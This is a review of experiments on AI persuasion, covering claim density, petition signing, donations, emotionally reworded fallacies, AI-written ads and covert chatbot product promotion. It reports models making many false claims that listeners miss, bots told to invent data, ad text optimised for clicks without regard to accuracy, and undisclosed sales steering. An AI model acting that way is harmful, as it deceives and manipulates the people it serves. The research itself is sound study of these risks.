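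None of this proves that the claims caused the difference, because the limit also made the messages shorter and slower as it reduced the number of claims. Long messages might persuade because they look thorough. The researchers raise the possibility that fast messages persuade because they leave readers less time to think of objections. The ratings don't prove it either, since people who weren't convinced by an argument will naturally say it was weak.

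The researchers randomized the prompts and the limit, but they did not randomize the number of claims by itself in either study. A prompt that asks for facts can also change a model's tone, structure and choice of argument, any of which might help persuade people.

Some of the figures don't fit the theory well. Judging from the reported increase, the trained debaters used only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the limited AI, which used 12. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would explain about a seventh of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as better claims or timing.

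Costello and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a model told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer replies. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so it could have missed a modest loss from having fewer claims. Even so, the result suggests that beyond some point, more facts add little.

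Persuasion may depend on finding the right fact, which would reconcile these findings. A persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener than a persuader who makes 12. A believer in a conspiracy theory has already told the model which evidence seems convincing, so the model can rebut that evidence directly and needs fewer claims. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by keeping the length and speed of the messages constant while varying how many claims they contain and how well those claims address the listener's stated reasons.

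### False claims and fading effects

Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". People's answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so, but the people talking to them could hardly tell. About four in ten of GPT-4o's claims were wrong under the information prompt. At that rate, a stream of factual claims can leave a listener worse informed than a touching but honest story would.

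Most of the effect on opinions eventually wore off. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Conspiracy beliefs may be different, as Costello and colleagues' earlier work found no substantial fading after two months. People who have changed their minds on a political issue will keep hearing arguments from the other side, but few people are likely to hear new evidence that the moon landing was faked.

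### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns often try to change people's minds so that they will vote, sign a petition or donate. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether the strategies that change minds also lead people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on the petition page and submitted them.

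The second experiment randomly assigned eight strategies, which allows a direct comparison between them. Signing was 19.7 points more common after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, averaged across the strategies.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely from all the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
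| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they failed to act | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
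| Impact information | Show what one person's action can achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue came last, even though they were among the most effective ways to change people's opinions of the petition. The best single strategies were making a plan and making a pledge, neither of which is obviously factual or emotional. They did better than emotional activation and anticipated regret, which are emotional appeals, and identity labeling, which is close to an aspirational appeal because it tells people that they are the kind of person who acts.

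Only 7.5 points separated the best strategy from the worst, and even the worst had a large effect. In the first experiment, information about the issue raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for a varied set of other prompts. The safest conclusion is that information loses its advantage when the goal is action. The claim that it is worse than other strategies rests mostly on the second experiment.

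The researchers found no correlation between how much a strategy changed opinions and how much it increased signing (0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second). With so few data points, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The results for learning are stronger evidence. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations above 0.8 in both experiments, but they did not produce more signatures.

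A likely reason is that opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A supporter of electoral reform needs a reason to fill in the form now rather than another statistic about unfair election results, and a plan or a pledge may provide that reason.

Alternatively, the strategy may matter less than the request. Every persuasive conversation included several minutes of requests to sign, while the neutral ones covered topics such as recycling or antibiotics. Some people may have signed because they were asked politely and at length. This would explain why eight very different strategies had such similar effects. An additional group given a plain request without any strategy would have shown how much the strategies contributed.

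People's choices do not always differ from their opinions, and in shopping the two seem to match. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued the products they picked at least as much as people who had chosen without one.

### Asking for money

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared how well AI and professional canvassers raised donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 points (about 7 pence per person), and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 points (about 21 pence).

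The model's instructions were to use facts about impact, meaning concrete information about what a donation achieves. This only appears to contradict the petition experiments, because the two kinds of fact serve different purposes. "Millions of children live in poverty" describes a problem and may even make a small gift seem pointless, whereas a donor who reads "One pound pays for a child's meal" (an invented example) learns what the gift will do.

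The experiment can't show that these facts caused the model's success. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI, a canvasser or a neutral chat, but every persuasive AI conversation used the same strategy, so there was no emotional version to compare it with. Claude might have raised more with a sad story, or just as much with no strategy.

Participants rated their conversation partner on seven mechanisms of persuasion, the same seven that the petition experiments had used as strategies. These included emotional activation, anticipated regret and both kinds of information. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest leads were on planning (15.0 points) and commitment (12.6), although its assigned strategy was impact information, where it led by 10.3. Claude may have used techniques beyond its instructions, or, as the researchers note, people who feel convinced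 might give high ratings to everything. The ratings describe how the conversations felt to participants, so they can't show which technique raised the money.

The effect did not last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Genç and colleagues did randomize emotional and rational appeals in the charity chatbots described earlier. Each of the 360 participants talked to one of eight bots for three minutes, then divided a virtual €10 between the bot's fictional wildlife charity and a charity they already preferred. The bot's overall style did not affect how much it raised. Pessimistic bots tended to raise more than optimistic ones, even though people trusted them less and felt worse after talking to them.

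The experiment was not sensitive enough to establish that emotion and reason work equally well, because it had only about 45 people per bot and the styles were hard to keep apart. A statistic about dying animals, for example, is both factual and upsetting. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to a pessimistic, rational bot recognized it as rational. The bots were also instructed to make up realistic data and stories, so even the "rational" appeals were not honest.

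Written appeals give AI less room for facts. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, ran two experiments in which about 1,300 Americans saw six short social media posts for cancer charities, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among the charities. In the first experiment, the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, where the human writers were members of the public competing for a prize, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The AI posts' advantage was consistent but tiny, at less than a third of a cent per post.

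The AI posts contained more positive emotion and more moral language than the human ones, but the study doesn't show that this is why they raised more money. The researchers randomized only who wrote the post and whether it matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. They measured the emotional wording afterwards, in an exploratory analysis. The AI posts also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, which could explain the result just as well. To isolate the effect of emotion, the researchers would have needed to keep each post's argument the same and change only how emotionally it was worded.

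The posts show that AI can have a small advantage without giving much information. They were limited to 280 characters, and those the model wrote averaged about 36 words, fewer than a debater typed in a single reply.

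## Does emotional wording make weak arguments harder to spot?

Emotional wording probably makes weak arguments slightly harder to spot. When language models added emotional wording to bad arguments, people were a little less likely to notice a flaw and worse at saying what kind of flaw it was. But they found the arguments hardly any more convincing. Part of the effect may come from how the researchers set up the task.

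### Changing the emotion but not the argument

Researchers can use a language model to make an argument more or less emotional without changing its content, then ask people to judge both versions.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, started with 250 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on a question, but one was chosen to be emotional and the other plain. GPT-4o then toned down the emotional one and added feeling to the plain one. Five people judged which argument was more convincing, or declared a tie, in four comparisons: the two originals, each original against the rewritten version of the other, and the two rewrites. Nobody compared an argument with its own rewrite, because people might have answered based on their beliefs about whether emotion should count.

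The arguments came in five sets of 50, three in English and two in German. Three sets came from parliamentary debates, mostly about wars, refugees and migration, and one came from an English debate website. The last was a German collection of arguments for statements such as "Sharks can get cancer".

Changing the emotion in an argument did not change people's choice in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate website, it helped and hurt about equally often. In the German collection, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

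GPT-4o did not always keep the content the same when it changed an argument's emotional wording. The plain version of an argument about sharks mentioned that scientists had already found cancer in them, which is about the best evidence one could give. GPT-4o's emotional version left this out and lamented the fate of these majestic animals. In a British speech about Ukraine, GPT-4o's toned-down version turned "millions in donations" into "financial contributions". Chen and Eger use these two cases to illustrate emotion hurting and helping. Emotion plausibly suits a speech about refugees better than an argument about shark biology, but lost evidence could also explain some of the difference in both cases. People who checked 50 of the rewrites rated their similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5 on average, which allows for small losses like these.

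The scoring also makes the direction of the effect hard to trust. Any switch after the first comparison counted as emotion helping if the judge had preferred the emotional original, and as emotion hurting if the judge had preferred the plain one. Judges who switched at random would therefore make emotion look helpful wherever the emotional originals had won more often, and harmful wherever the plain ones had. Showing people the same unchanged pair twice would have shown how often they switch for no reason. The finding that most choices stayed the same is more reliable, because random switching would have produced fewer unchanged choices.

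### The same fallacy in emotional wording

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, used the rewriting method to study fallacies, errors in reasoning that can make a bad argument look sound. For example, "Sometimes flu vaccines don't work; therefore vaccines are useless" is a faulty generalization because it judges all vaccines by a few failures. The researchers also included circular arguments, appeals to popularity, attacks on a person instead of a claim, and arguments that mistake coincidence for cause.

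They tried four ways of adding emotion. The table applies each to an invented faulty generalization: "My neighbor's phone caught fire while charging, so this brand is dangerous."

| Strategy | What the model does | The phone argument |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | Uses words with strong positive or negative associations | "My poor neighbor's phone tragically caught fire while charging, so this shameful brand is dangerous." |
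| Vivid language | Uses descriptive or sensory words | "Orange flames burst from my neighbor's phone while it was charging, so this brand is a firebomb." |
| Imagery | Adds a sentence that paints a mental picture | The plain argument, then "Imagine smoke creeping under your daughter's door." |
| Storytelling | Adds a personal story | The plain argument, then "I held her hand that night while firefighters searched the house." |

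All four versions have the same flaw, since one fire is very weak evidence about a brand that has sold millions of phones. Readers may overlook it in the imagery version because they are picturing the smoke, whereas the plain version gives them little else to think about.

The vivid version also makes a stronger claim than the original, because "a firebomb" is worse than "dangerous". In a preliminary test, vivid language preserved the original reasoning in only 74% of the arguments checked, so the researchers dropped it from the main study. Storytelling can change an argument too. In one example, the story version adds that a speaker who believes in ghosts took a trip to a haunted hotel that produced "compelling evidence". Readers who find that version less flawed may be responding to the new claim as well as the emotion.

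The main study used 200 fallacious arguments from educational websites and 800 emotional versions of them. Four now-dated models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, generated the emotional versions. Three people read each argument, chose the fallacy they thought it contained and the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was.

Readers labeled 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional ones. Their ability to name the right fallacy fell further, with the F1 score dropping 14.5%, from 0.56 to 0.48. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing a type of fallacy and naming it where it is absent. Even with the original arguments, readers often chose the wrong type of fallacy.

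Storytelling and loaded words lowered the score most, to about 0.47 each, while imagery lowered it to 0.51. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words lower it more because they are mixed into the argument, whereas an added sentence leaves the original intact. That explanation fits imagery, which adds a sentence, but not storytelling, which also adds one and lowered the score about as much as loaded words did.

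The emotional versions were 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, a negligible difference. Most readers found the arguments bad in any wording, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5. People may sense that an argument is weak without being able to name the fallacy, and sensing the weakness matters more for resisting persuasion.

### Did readers really miss the flaw?

The answer options, rather than readers being less alert, could explain some of the drop. Readers chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and they were supposed to choose "none" if they noticed a fallacy that wasn't listed. Researchers often classify emotional appeals as a fallacy, but this wasn't one of the five. So a reader who objected to the emotional wording itself might have answered "none", which counted as failing to spot anything.

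Every argument in the study was also fallacious, so a reader who distrusted everything would have noticed every flaw. Without sound arguments for comparison, the study cannot show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just more willing to accept any argument.

The study also had no rewrites that added unemotional text. A dull sentence about the neighbor's furniture might distract readers as much as one about smoke, in which case the problem would be the extra text rather than the emotion.

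### Fear, sadness and enjoyment

Readers' success at naming fallacies varied with the emotion they reported:

| Emotion felt most strongly | F1 for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.53 |
| Anger | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 0.46 |
| None | 0.44 |
| Sadness | 0.34 |
| Fear | 0.28 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fear and sadness impair reasoning. Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment also found the arguments more convincing than readers who felt nothing. But the researchers did not randomly assign what people felt, so people's reasoning may have affected their emotions instead. Someone who misses the flaw in the phone argument believes that the phone is dangerous, and so has a reason to be afraid. Noticing the flaw may also annoy people, which could explain why angry readers did well.

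People also disagreed about the emotions. In the preliminary test, three people rated each argument's emotional appeal on a three-point scale. The average correlation between their ratings was only 0.20, so one person's rating explained about 4% of the variation in another's. In the main study, agreement on which emotion an argument evoked was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

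The low agreement between raters doesn't invalidate the comparison between original and emotional versions, which depends on the text people read, not on how they rated its emotion. These raters and two students who repeated the check also found the rewrites more emotional on average. But because the raters agreed so little, the study can't establish that stronger emotion hides a fallacy better, and its ranking of individual emotions is only suggestive.

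### When an emotion fits the facts

Emotional wording can sometimes help people judge well. Chen and colleagues point out that fear is justified when a house is burning. A frightening warning may inform the people inside better than a calm one, because it conveys how urgent the danger is. An emotion is fitting when the facts support it, but emotions can also make people misjudge the facts.

In *Appeal to the Angry Emotions*, Brinton (1988) proposed judging an emotional appeal by asking whether the reasons given would, if true, justify the feeling, and whether the strength of the feeling suits those reasons. Whether the reasons are true is a separate matter. He applied this test to an 1846 speech in England by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. Douglass wanted his audience to feel indignant at American slaveholders, and he spent most of the speech describing the cruelties of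 slavery. In Brinton's analysis, those descriptions are the premises and the indignation is the conclusion, so listeners who stayed calm would have missed the point.

The right strength of an emotion is harder to judge than the right kind. *Shaming Into Argumentation* (2006) quotes a later suggestion by Brinton that appropriate embellishment makes an audience experience a situation as first-hand observers would. That standard works well for Douglass's speech but badly for the phone fire. Anyone who saw the fire would have been terrified, but would not have learned how often these phones burn, so the fire justifies sympathy for the neighbor but not fear of the whole brand.

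*Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) tested how people judge emotional arguments when each is paired with a short passage of facts. People rated 1,176 of these pairs on whether the facts supported the argument, whether the kind and strength of emotion fitted the facts, and whether the appeal was socially acceptable. They also rated how justified the appeal was overall.

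One argument called for an end to animal research because animals suffer "agonizing pain, suffering and death". The researchers paired it with a passage about a test in which animals have a substance pumped into their stomachs until they die, which can take weeks. People rated the emotional appeal 5 out of 5 for how justified it was. When the passage described mild discomfort and a temporary loss of appetite, the same appeal got 1 out of 5.

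Keeping the wording the same and changing the facts is the right approach, but this example doesn't isolate the effect of emotion. The milder passage contradicts the claim that the animals are in agony, so people could reject the argument as false without considering whether pity was appropriate.

When two arguments came with the same facts, raters gave the more emotional one a lower score for justification in only about a fifth of cases, so strong emotion was not a fault in itself. Chen and Eger also report that the overall rating depended least on whether the facts supported the argument, which is less surprising given that their instructions told people to base that rating on the other three criteria. The ratings were also subjective. The correlation between people's overall ratings was just 0.39, even after the researchers kept only the three most consistent of the five raters in each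 group. Two language models did slightly worse at predicting the ratings, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.35.

People in this experiment were given the facts, whereas the reader of an advertisement often has only the appeal. A better test would measure how the wording affects people's beliefs. For example, researchers could accurately describe one phone with a serious risk of catching fire and another with a negligible risk, each in both plain and emotional wording. Each participant would read one of the four descriptions and rate how worried they are from 0 to 100.

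Plain descriptions might produce an average worry of 40 for a phone with a serious risk and 10 for a phone with a negligible one. If emotional wording raises worry about the dangerous phone to 80 and leaves the other at 10, it has helped people take a real danger seriously. If it raises both to 80, people can no longer tell the dangerous phone from the safe one, and the emotion is distorting their judgment.

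## What do AI-written advertisements appeal to, and do they beat human ones?

AI-written advertisements use whatever appeal the prompt specifies, and they do about as well as human ones. People who compare the two side by side often prefer the AI version. In live campaigns, AI versions have sometimes drawn fewer clicks than human ones, sometimes about the same number, and sometimes up to about 50% more. There is much less evidence about sales. Very little evidence supports the popular explanation that AI versions do better, when they do, because their copy is more aspirational.

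### One line for one personality

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with advertisements for a phone called the Xphone. The first tested whether a model can write for a particular personality. GPT-3.5 wrote one line for people high in openness, who enjoy new ideas, and one for people high in neuroticism, who worry easily. The human-written lines for the same two traits came from an earlier study.

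Each of 400 Americans saw one of the four lines under the same picture. They rated the product, their intention to buy it and their interest in learning more, all on five-point scales. They then saw all four lines together, picked a favorite and took a personality test.

People high in openness reported an average purchase intention of 4.14 for the AI-written line aimed at openness, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The line aimed at neuroticism had no such benefit, with people high in neuroticism averaging 3.77 and others 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that an advertisement that touches on people's anxieties makes them cautious.

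The openness result is weaker evidence for personalization than it looks, because it comes from comparing different people reading the same line. People who enjoy new things may like most phone advertisements. To show that the match mattered, researchers would need to check whether these people preferred the openness line to the neuroticism line by more than other people did.

Among people whose personality matched the line, AI and human lines received similar ratings. When people chose among all four lines, 51.1% picked an AI line and 48.9% a human one, but the results differed by trait. People chose the human openness line more often than the AI one (31.8% to 26.2%), and the AI neuroticism line more often than the human one (24.9% to 17.0%). With only two AI lines and two human ones, a different pair of human lines could easily have changed the overall result.

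### Four principles, four pairs of advertisements

For the second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues recruited 800 Americans and used complete advertisements with text and pictures. Each advertisement relied on one of four principles: authority, scarcity, consensus (another name for social proof) or cognition. Only the first three are on Cialdini's list. Cognition is the rational appeal because it is based on logic and product features.

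Two hundred people saw each pair, with the AI and human versions in random order. They chose the one they preferred and explained why. The researchers asked which one AI had made only after that.

| Principle | Chose the AI version | Chose the human version | p-value | Correctly guessed which was AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 63.0% | 37.0% | <0.001 | 62.5% |
| Consensus | 62.5% | 37.5% | <0.001 | 75.5% |
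| Cognition | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.007 | 64.5% |
| Scarcity | 51.5% | 48.5% | 0.671 | 31.0% |
| All four | 59.1% | 40.9% | <0.001 | 58.4% |

The AI-written advertisements clearly beat the human ones on every principle except scarcity, where they had no real advantage. The researchers explain this by saying that shoppers recognize lines such as "Act now!" as pressure and resist them whoever wrote them. That could be true, but both advertisements in the pair used scarcity, so the tie might equally mean that this human advertisement was better made than the other three human ones.

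These figures measure how far AI led when the AI and human advertisements used the same principle. They do not establish which appeal sells best, because nobody compared an authority advertisement with a cognition one. The difference between 63.0% for authority and 59.5% for cognition could easily be due to chance with groups of 200, so there is no sign that AI was worse at the rational appeal than at authority or consensus.

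A more serious weakness is that each principle was tested with only one pair of advertisements. Eight hundred people are enough to compare four pairs precisely, but four pairs provide little evidence about AI advertising in general. If chance decided each pair, the same side would win all four about one time in eight.

Meguellati and colleagues do not say who made the human advertisements in this experiment, which matters because beating a leading agency would mean far more than beating an amateur. For the AI ones, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 each produced candidates, Midjourney generated the pictures, and one of the researchers selected the final version. The researchers call this a conservative test because the person selecting had no training in advertising. But picking the best of several candidates helps either side, and that person knew what the experiment was about.

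### Does aspirational language explain the win?

Meguellati and colleagues attribute much of the AI advertisements' success to aspirational messages, which promise improvement or status instead of describing the phone. They base this on participants' comments about their choices, which included 36 mentions of "inspiring" and 15 of "elevating" for the AI advertisements. One participant liked that the AI version addressed "how the product will improve your life". Participants tended to call the human advertisements relatable, simple and direct.

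Even if 36 different people wrote "inspiring", they would make up less than 5% of the sample. "Professional" appeared 44 times, and it could describe the layout as easily as the message. People who chose the AI version also often praised its colors. One wrote that the darker colors gave the picture the mood of "a professor's lecture room". Someone who likes a picture may well call the whole advertisement inspiring, and people are often wrong about why they chose something.

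The researchers did not measure how aspirational the texts were, and the ads differed in their pictures as well as their words. The AI ad also beat the human one in the cognition pair, which was meant to argue from features, although the AI text may have included some aspirational language there too.

A fair test would have people and models each write a plain line and an aspirational line for the same picture. A plain line might be "Takes sharp photos in low light", and an aspirational one "For people who see what others miss" (both invented). If aspiration explains AI's lead, the lead should mostly disappear when both write in the same style.

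### The "detection penalty"

Of the participants who correctly guessed the AI-made advertisement, 50.3% had chosen it, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong. Meguellati and colleagues call this 21.2-point difference a "detection penalty" and conclude that AI advertisements are good enough to overcome it.

However, participants had already chosen before anyone mentioned AI. Some may have suspected it earlier, but their choice could also have influenced their guess about which advertisement AI made. People who assume that AI makes worse advertisements will tend to attribute the one they rejected to AI. This fits the counts, since 470 of the 800 participants attributed the rejected advertisement to AI.

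The claim that AI wins despite the penalty also depends on a faulty comparison. Among people who guessed correctly, 50.3% chose the AI version and 49.7% chose the human one, which is effectively a tie. The researchers instead compared the 50.3% with the human advertisements' 40.9% share in the whole sample.

The four pairs show no sign of a penalty either. The AI consensus advertisement won easily even though three-quarters of participants identified it as AI-written. The AI scarcity advertisement did worst, and fewer than a third identified it. A penalty should produce the opposite pattern, although four pairs are too few to settle the matter. Measuring the effect of knowing that an advertisement is AI-written requires telling some people beforehand and not others, as experiments with AI labels do.

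### Is AI worse at emotional advertisements?

Human-made advertisements outperformed AI-generated ones in Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026), which tested ten pairs of video advertisements for major brands with 3,000 American viewers. Ipsos used Google's Gemini to infer the creative brief behind each original commercial and plan a new one from it, then used OpenAI's Sora 2 to generate the video. The human versions scored 14% higher on an index of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on one of long-term brand health.

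Ipsos, a market research firm, concludes that AI does best with direct, product-driven advertisements and struggles with emotion and storytelling. Its AI commercials for Febreze and Herbal Essences performed well. They presented a problem, a solution and a reason to believe. Its AI commercial for Fiat was meant to be defiant and playful but was among the least emotionally stirring of the set. The most effective of all 20 commercials was a heartwarming holiday story that people made for Chewy, a pet supplies company.

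The Cheerios pair doesn't fit this conclusion. Its brief made an emotional appeal, promising a healthy heart "so you can be there for the ones who need you most", and both versions scored near the top of Ipsos's database. Ipsos credits the quality of the brief, which suggests that AI can carry out a good emotional idea when someone supplies it. The general claim about emotion is based on a handful of commercials.

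The comparison was also demanding for the AI ads, since professional teams with real budgets made the human commercials. Those commercials dated from before 2021, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), so some viewers may have already seen them. Syracuse, whose researchers worked on the test, called the gap surprisingly slim.

*Minds Versus Codes* (Shitova, 2026), however, found that AI-driven advertisements matched or beat human-led ones at evoking emotion, based on neurophysiological measurements and qualitative responses from viewers. The reactions included empathy, surprise and fascination, though the last two may be responses to the technology more than to the product.

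People did better than AI in at least one test of written copy, where pictures could not influence the ratings. In *The Impact of Collaboration with AI Technology on Human Performance*, Cao (2025) had 100 people write short advertisements for Twitter. Independent raters found the human-written ones more appealing and more relevant than fully AI-generated ones.

None of these comparisons changed only the type of appeal. Genç and colleagues came closer with their charity chatbots, whose style made no clear difference to donations. In small laboratory experiments, AI-generated marketing content drew more engagement when it offered enjoyment than when it stressed usefulness. But people who engage with marketing content may not buy anything, and human-made content might have produced the same result.

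### Clicks in live campaigns

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 16 billion views of advertisements that the company Taboola placed on news and other websites in the summer of 2023. None of the advertisements carried an AI label. In campaigns that used both kinds of image, advertisements with AI images got clicks on 0.76% of views, compared with 0.65% for those with human-made images.

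The AI images' apparent lead of 17% may not be due to AI, because advertisers chose when to use it and may have used it in their better campaigns. When the researchers compared AI and human images that the same advertiser had launched on the same day for the same product, the difference disappeared. AI-written captions made no detectable difference either, though that estimate is very imprecise.

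Exner and colleagues asked people whether each image looked AI-made. AI images drew more clicks than human-made images only when they looked human-made. The researchers infer that viewers react against images they suspect are artificial, but they did not randomly assign how artificial an image looked. A distorted hand, for example, makes a picture look AI-made and also lowers its quality, and the researchers' adjustments for features such as color and sharpness would not fully remove that problem.

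AI images have done better in later experiments. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that fully AI-made advertisements drew up to 19% more clicks than ones made by human experts, while using AI to edit the experts' designs did not significantly increase clicks. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the 19% comes from a field study on Google's display network, which places banner advertisements across millions of websites and apps.

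INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports a larger lead. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built a system that learned which AI-made nature scenes worked for an outdoor-activities company on Instagram. Its images had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. A second test 18 months later compared the system's images with the company's then-current campaign. The rates were 3.38% and 3.24%, so the lead shrank from about 50% to about 4%. The later campaign may have been better than the first designer's work.

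AI can also raise clicks without choosing an ad's appeal. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Personalized AI video ads* describes a field experiment in which personalized AI videos drew 6.5% more clicks than a generic video. The company's marketing team wrote the message and used AI only to produce the videos.

### Training a model on clicks

The most direct comparison of AI-written and human-written advertisements comes from the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary language model write titles for a million products and showed them to shoppers alongside the human titles. Most of the AI titles drew fewer clicks than the human ones. After the researchers trained a model on the titles that had drawn more clicks, its titles still outperformed the human ones only 42.1%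 of the time.

Part of the trouble was that many products had few views, so a title could win by luck and the model could learn nothing useful from it. The improved method had the model imitate proven titles in a range of styles. It also gave more weight to large wins that recurred in a second, identical test. The resulting titles drew 1.11% more clicks than the human ones and earned 1.02% more revenue per thousand views.

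Meta used a similar idea for a tool that rewrites advertisers' text on Facebook. The tool's earlier model had learned from examples written to instructions such as "empathize" and "focus selling point", which roughly correspond to emotional and rational appeals. As Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, they then trained it to maximize a score:

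Score = predicted click appeal − β × departure from the earlier model − α × length

The prediction came from past advertisements that differed only in their text, and β and α weighted the two penalties. In a ten-week experiment with about 35,000 advertisers, the click rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% over the earlier AI model, not over human writers.

The score does not reward accuracy, so an invented discount that draws as many clicks as a real one would score just as well. Advertisers must approve each text before it runs, so keeping false claims out depends on their honesty. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the training made the text more emotional, more factual or less accurate.

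### Do preferences and clicks predict sales?

Researchers mostly count clicks because purchases are rare, which makes differences in sales hard to detect. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for training on clicks. In the Taboola data, AI images had no significant effect on the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other goal.

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analyzed randomized experiments from 2023 and 2024 at a large international online retailer, with enough shoppers to measure spending. Three of the experiments involved AI-written promotion.

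| What AI wrote | Size of the experiment | Change in purchase rate | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million shoppers | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Promotional phone notifications | 13.7 million shoppers | +3.0% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles for Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | −2.3% (not significant) | −4.5% (not significant) |

Nearly half of the products the retailer sells directly had little or no descriptive text, and the retailer added the AI descriptions to any human text instead of replacing it. The gain may therefore mean that products sell better with some information than with none, not that AI describes them better than people do.

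The AI-written notifications probably had a larger effect than the table shows, since only about 40% of the shoppers in the AI group received one. AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages and people wrote about 2,000, so variety may have mattered more than style. The Google titles apparently failed because the model left out keywords that such titles normally contain.

Misleading copy should cause more returns, but returns fell by 3.9% for the descriptions and 11.4% for the notifications, which is some reassurance that the copy was honest. However, Fang and colleagues caution that some unhappy customers keep a product because returning it is too much trouble, which seems especially likely for cheap goods from abroad.

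None of these experiments measured both stated preference and purchases for the same advertisements, so the 59.1% preference in Meguellati and colleagues' experiment can't be converted into sales. More careful tests than a forced choice do seem to give some information about sales. Ipsos compared its short-term index with market data more than 1,000 times, and top-scoring advertisements had a 44% higher sales lift on average. But that index combines how well viewers remember the brand with whether they would consider buying it, which is quite different from which advertisement they prefer.

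### Does the best appeal depend on the product?

Which appeal works better probably depends on how much the buyer has left to learn. Someone choosing an expensive laptop has good reason to study its features, while someone buying a familiar snack has little left to learn and may respond more to a pleasant mood. The retail experiments partly fit this idea, because adding product descriptions raised sales at a retailer whose pages often had little text. New and less active customers also tended to gain more from the retailer's AI tools.

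But the evidence is indirect. Cheerios are cheap and familiar, and their brief combined a health claim with an appeal to family, so their success could support either kind of appeal. Ipsos also used only one brief per brand, so it couldn't separate the effect of the product from that of the appeal. Meguellati and colleagues advertised only one phone.

Meta could investigate this with data it already has. Many of its advertisers run several texts with the same picture for the same product. Researchers could label each text as rational, emotional or aspirational and compare the results across thousands of products, preferably counting purchases as well as clicks.

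## Can shoppers tell when a chatbot is selling to them?

Shoppers mostly can't tell when a chatbot is selling to them. In an experiment with 2,012 American e-book readers, 61% of shoppers chose a book that the chatbot had been told to promote, and only 22% noticed any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label made little difference. ChatGPT now carries ads, but OpenAI says they don't affect its answers. If so, they would be much less persuasive than the sales talk in the experiment.

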